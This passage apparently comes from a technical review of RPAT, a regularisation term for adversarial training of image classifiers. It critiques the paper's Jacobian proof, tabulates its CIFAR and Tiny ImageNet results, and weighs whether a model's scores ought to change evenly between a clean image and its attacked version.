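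where MSE is the mean squared difference, λ = 1 and α = 0.5. At the midpoint, the added term is 16 times the mean squared gap between z(x\*) and the average of z(x) and z(x′). If the scores are (4, 0) on the clean image and (1, 2) on the attacked one, the penalty is zero when the midpoint scores are (2.5, 1) and 26 when they are still (4, 0).

### What the Jacobian theorem proves

The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the class scores with respect to the colour values. Wang and Liu state that under robust perception J(x + αΔ) approaches J(x), and that this limits how fast the scores can change anywhere, which should make the decision boundary smoother.

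The proof derives J(x)Δ ≈ J(x + αΔ)Δ and then cancels Δ from both sides. That step isn't valid, because Δ is a single direction and the Jacobian can still change in the others. For example, the function h = x₁ + x₁x₂ rises at a constant rate from (0, 0) to (1, 0), but its derivative with respect to x₂ increases from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, requiring the output to change evenly along the attack constrains the Jacobian in only one of 3,072 input directions.

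A constant rate of change along that direction is still useful. If the scores are exactly linear between the clean input and its worst-case perturbation, and the true class has the highest score at both ends, it also has the highest score everywhere in between. This rules out the decision boundary distortion seen in single-step training.

### Results for RPAT

Wang and Liu trained ResNet-18 at 8/255 with three runs per setting. The cells give clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack before and after adding the new term.

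| Data set and base method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD-AT | 82.92 → 83.20 | 46.74 → 48.00 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 79.67 → 80.02 | 47.62 → 47.47 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-AT | 56.56 → 58.22 | 25.02 → 24.88 |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 55.39 → 57.50 | 24.51 → 25.05 |
| Tiny ImageNet, PGD-AT | 46.32 → 47.68 | 17.07 → 17.77 |
| Tiny ImageNet, TRADES | 46.75 → 48.77 | 16.60 → 16.92 |

Clean accuracy rises in every row, by 1.3 points on average. Accuracy under AutoAttack rises by 0.4 points on average but falls slightly in two rows. The paper doesn't report variation between runs, so the smaller changes could be noise. Adding the term to ReBAT, a 2023 method that averages weights, raised a Wide-ResNet's accuracy from 85.25% to 86.76% on clean images and from 54.78% to 54.97% under AutoAttack.

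These gains are much smaller than AVmixup's, but they come from a much harder test. Using an earlier layer instead of the class scores changed accuracy under AutoAttack by only about 0.1 points, and other ways of measuring the difference also had little effect.

### Whether even change is desirable

If the true class is the same at x and x′, it seems an ideal classifier's output should not change between them. It would stay constant across the whole box and change only where the image starts to show something else. On this view, a model whose scores change steadily towards the boundary is responding to a perturbation it should ignore.

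Wang and Liu reply that a change in the output does no harm "as long as the final prediction remains unchanged". They argue that an output that is flat in the direction of the attack has no gradient there, so training cannot use it to move the boundary. Stutz and colleagues' argument about larger perturbations supports the same conclusion. A flat output has to fall somewhere, and a steep fall just beyond the perturbation budget leaves the model open to slightly larger attacks.

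The reply describes a different objective from the one RPAT minimises. The added term doesn't require the prediction to stay the same. In the example above, the term is zero for scores of (4, 0), (2.5, 1) and (1, 2), although the attack succeeds, and only the cross-entropy on x′ penalises the mistake. The term doesn't require the scores to change either, since it is also zero when they are identical at all three points. It therefore allows the constant scores that RPAT's critics would prefer, and penalises only scores that change nonlinearly between the clean input and x′.
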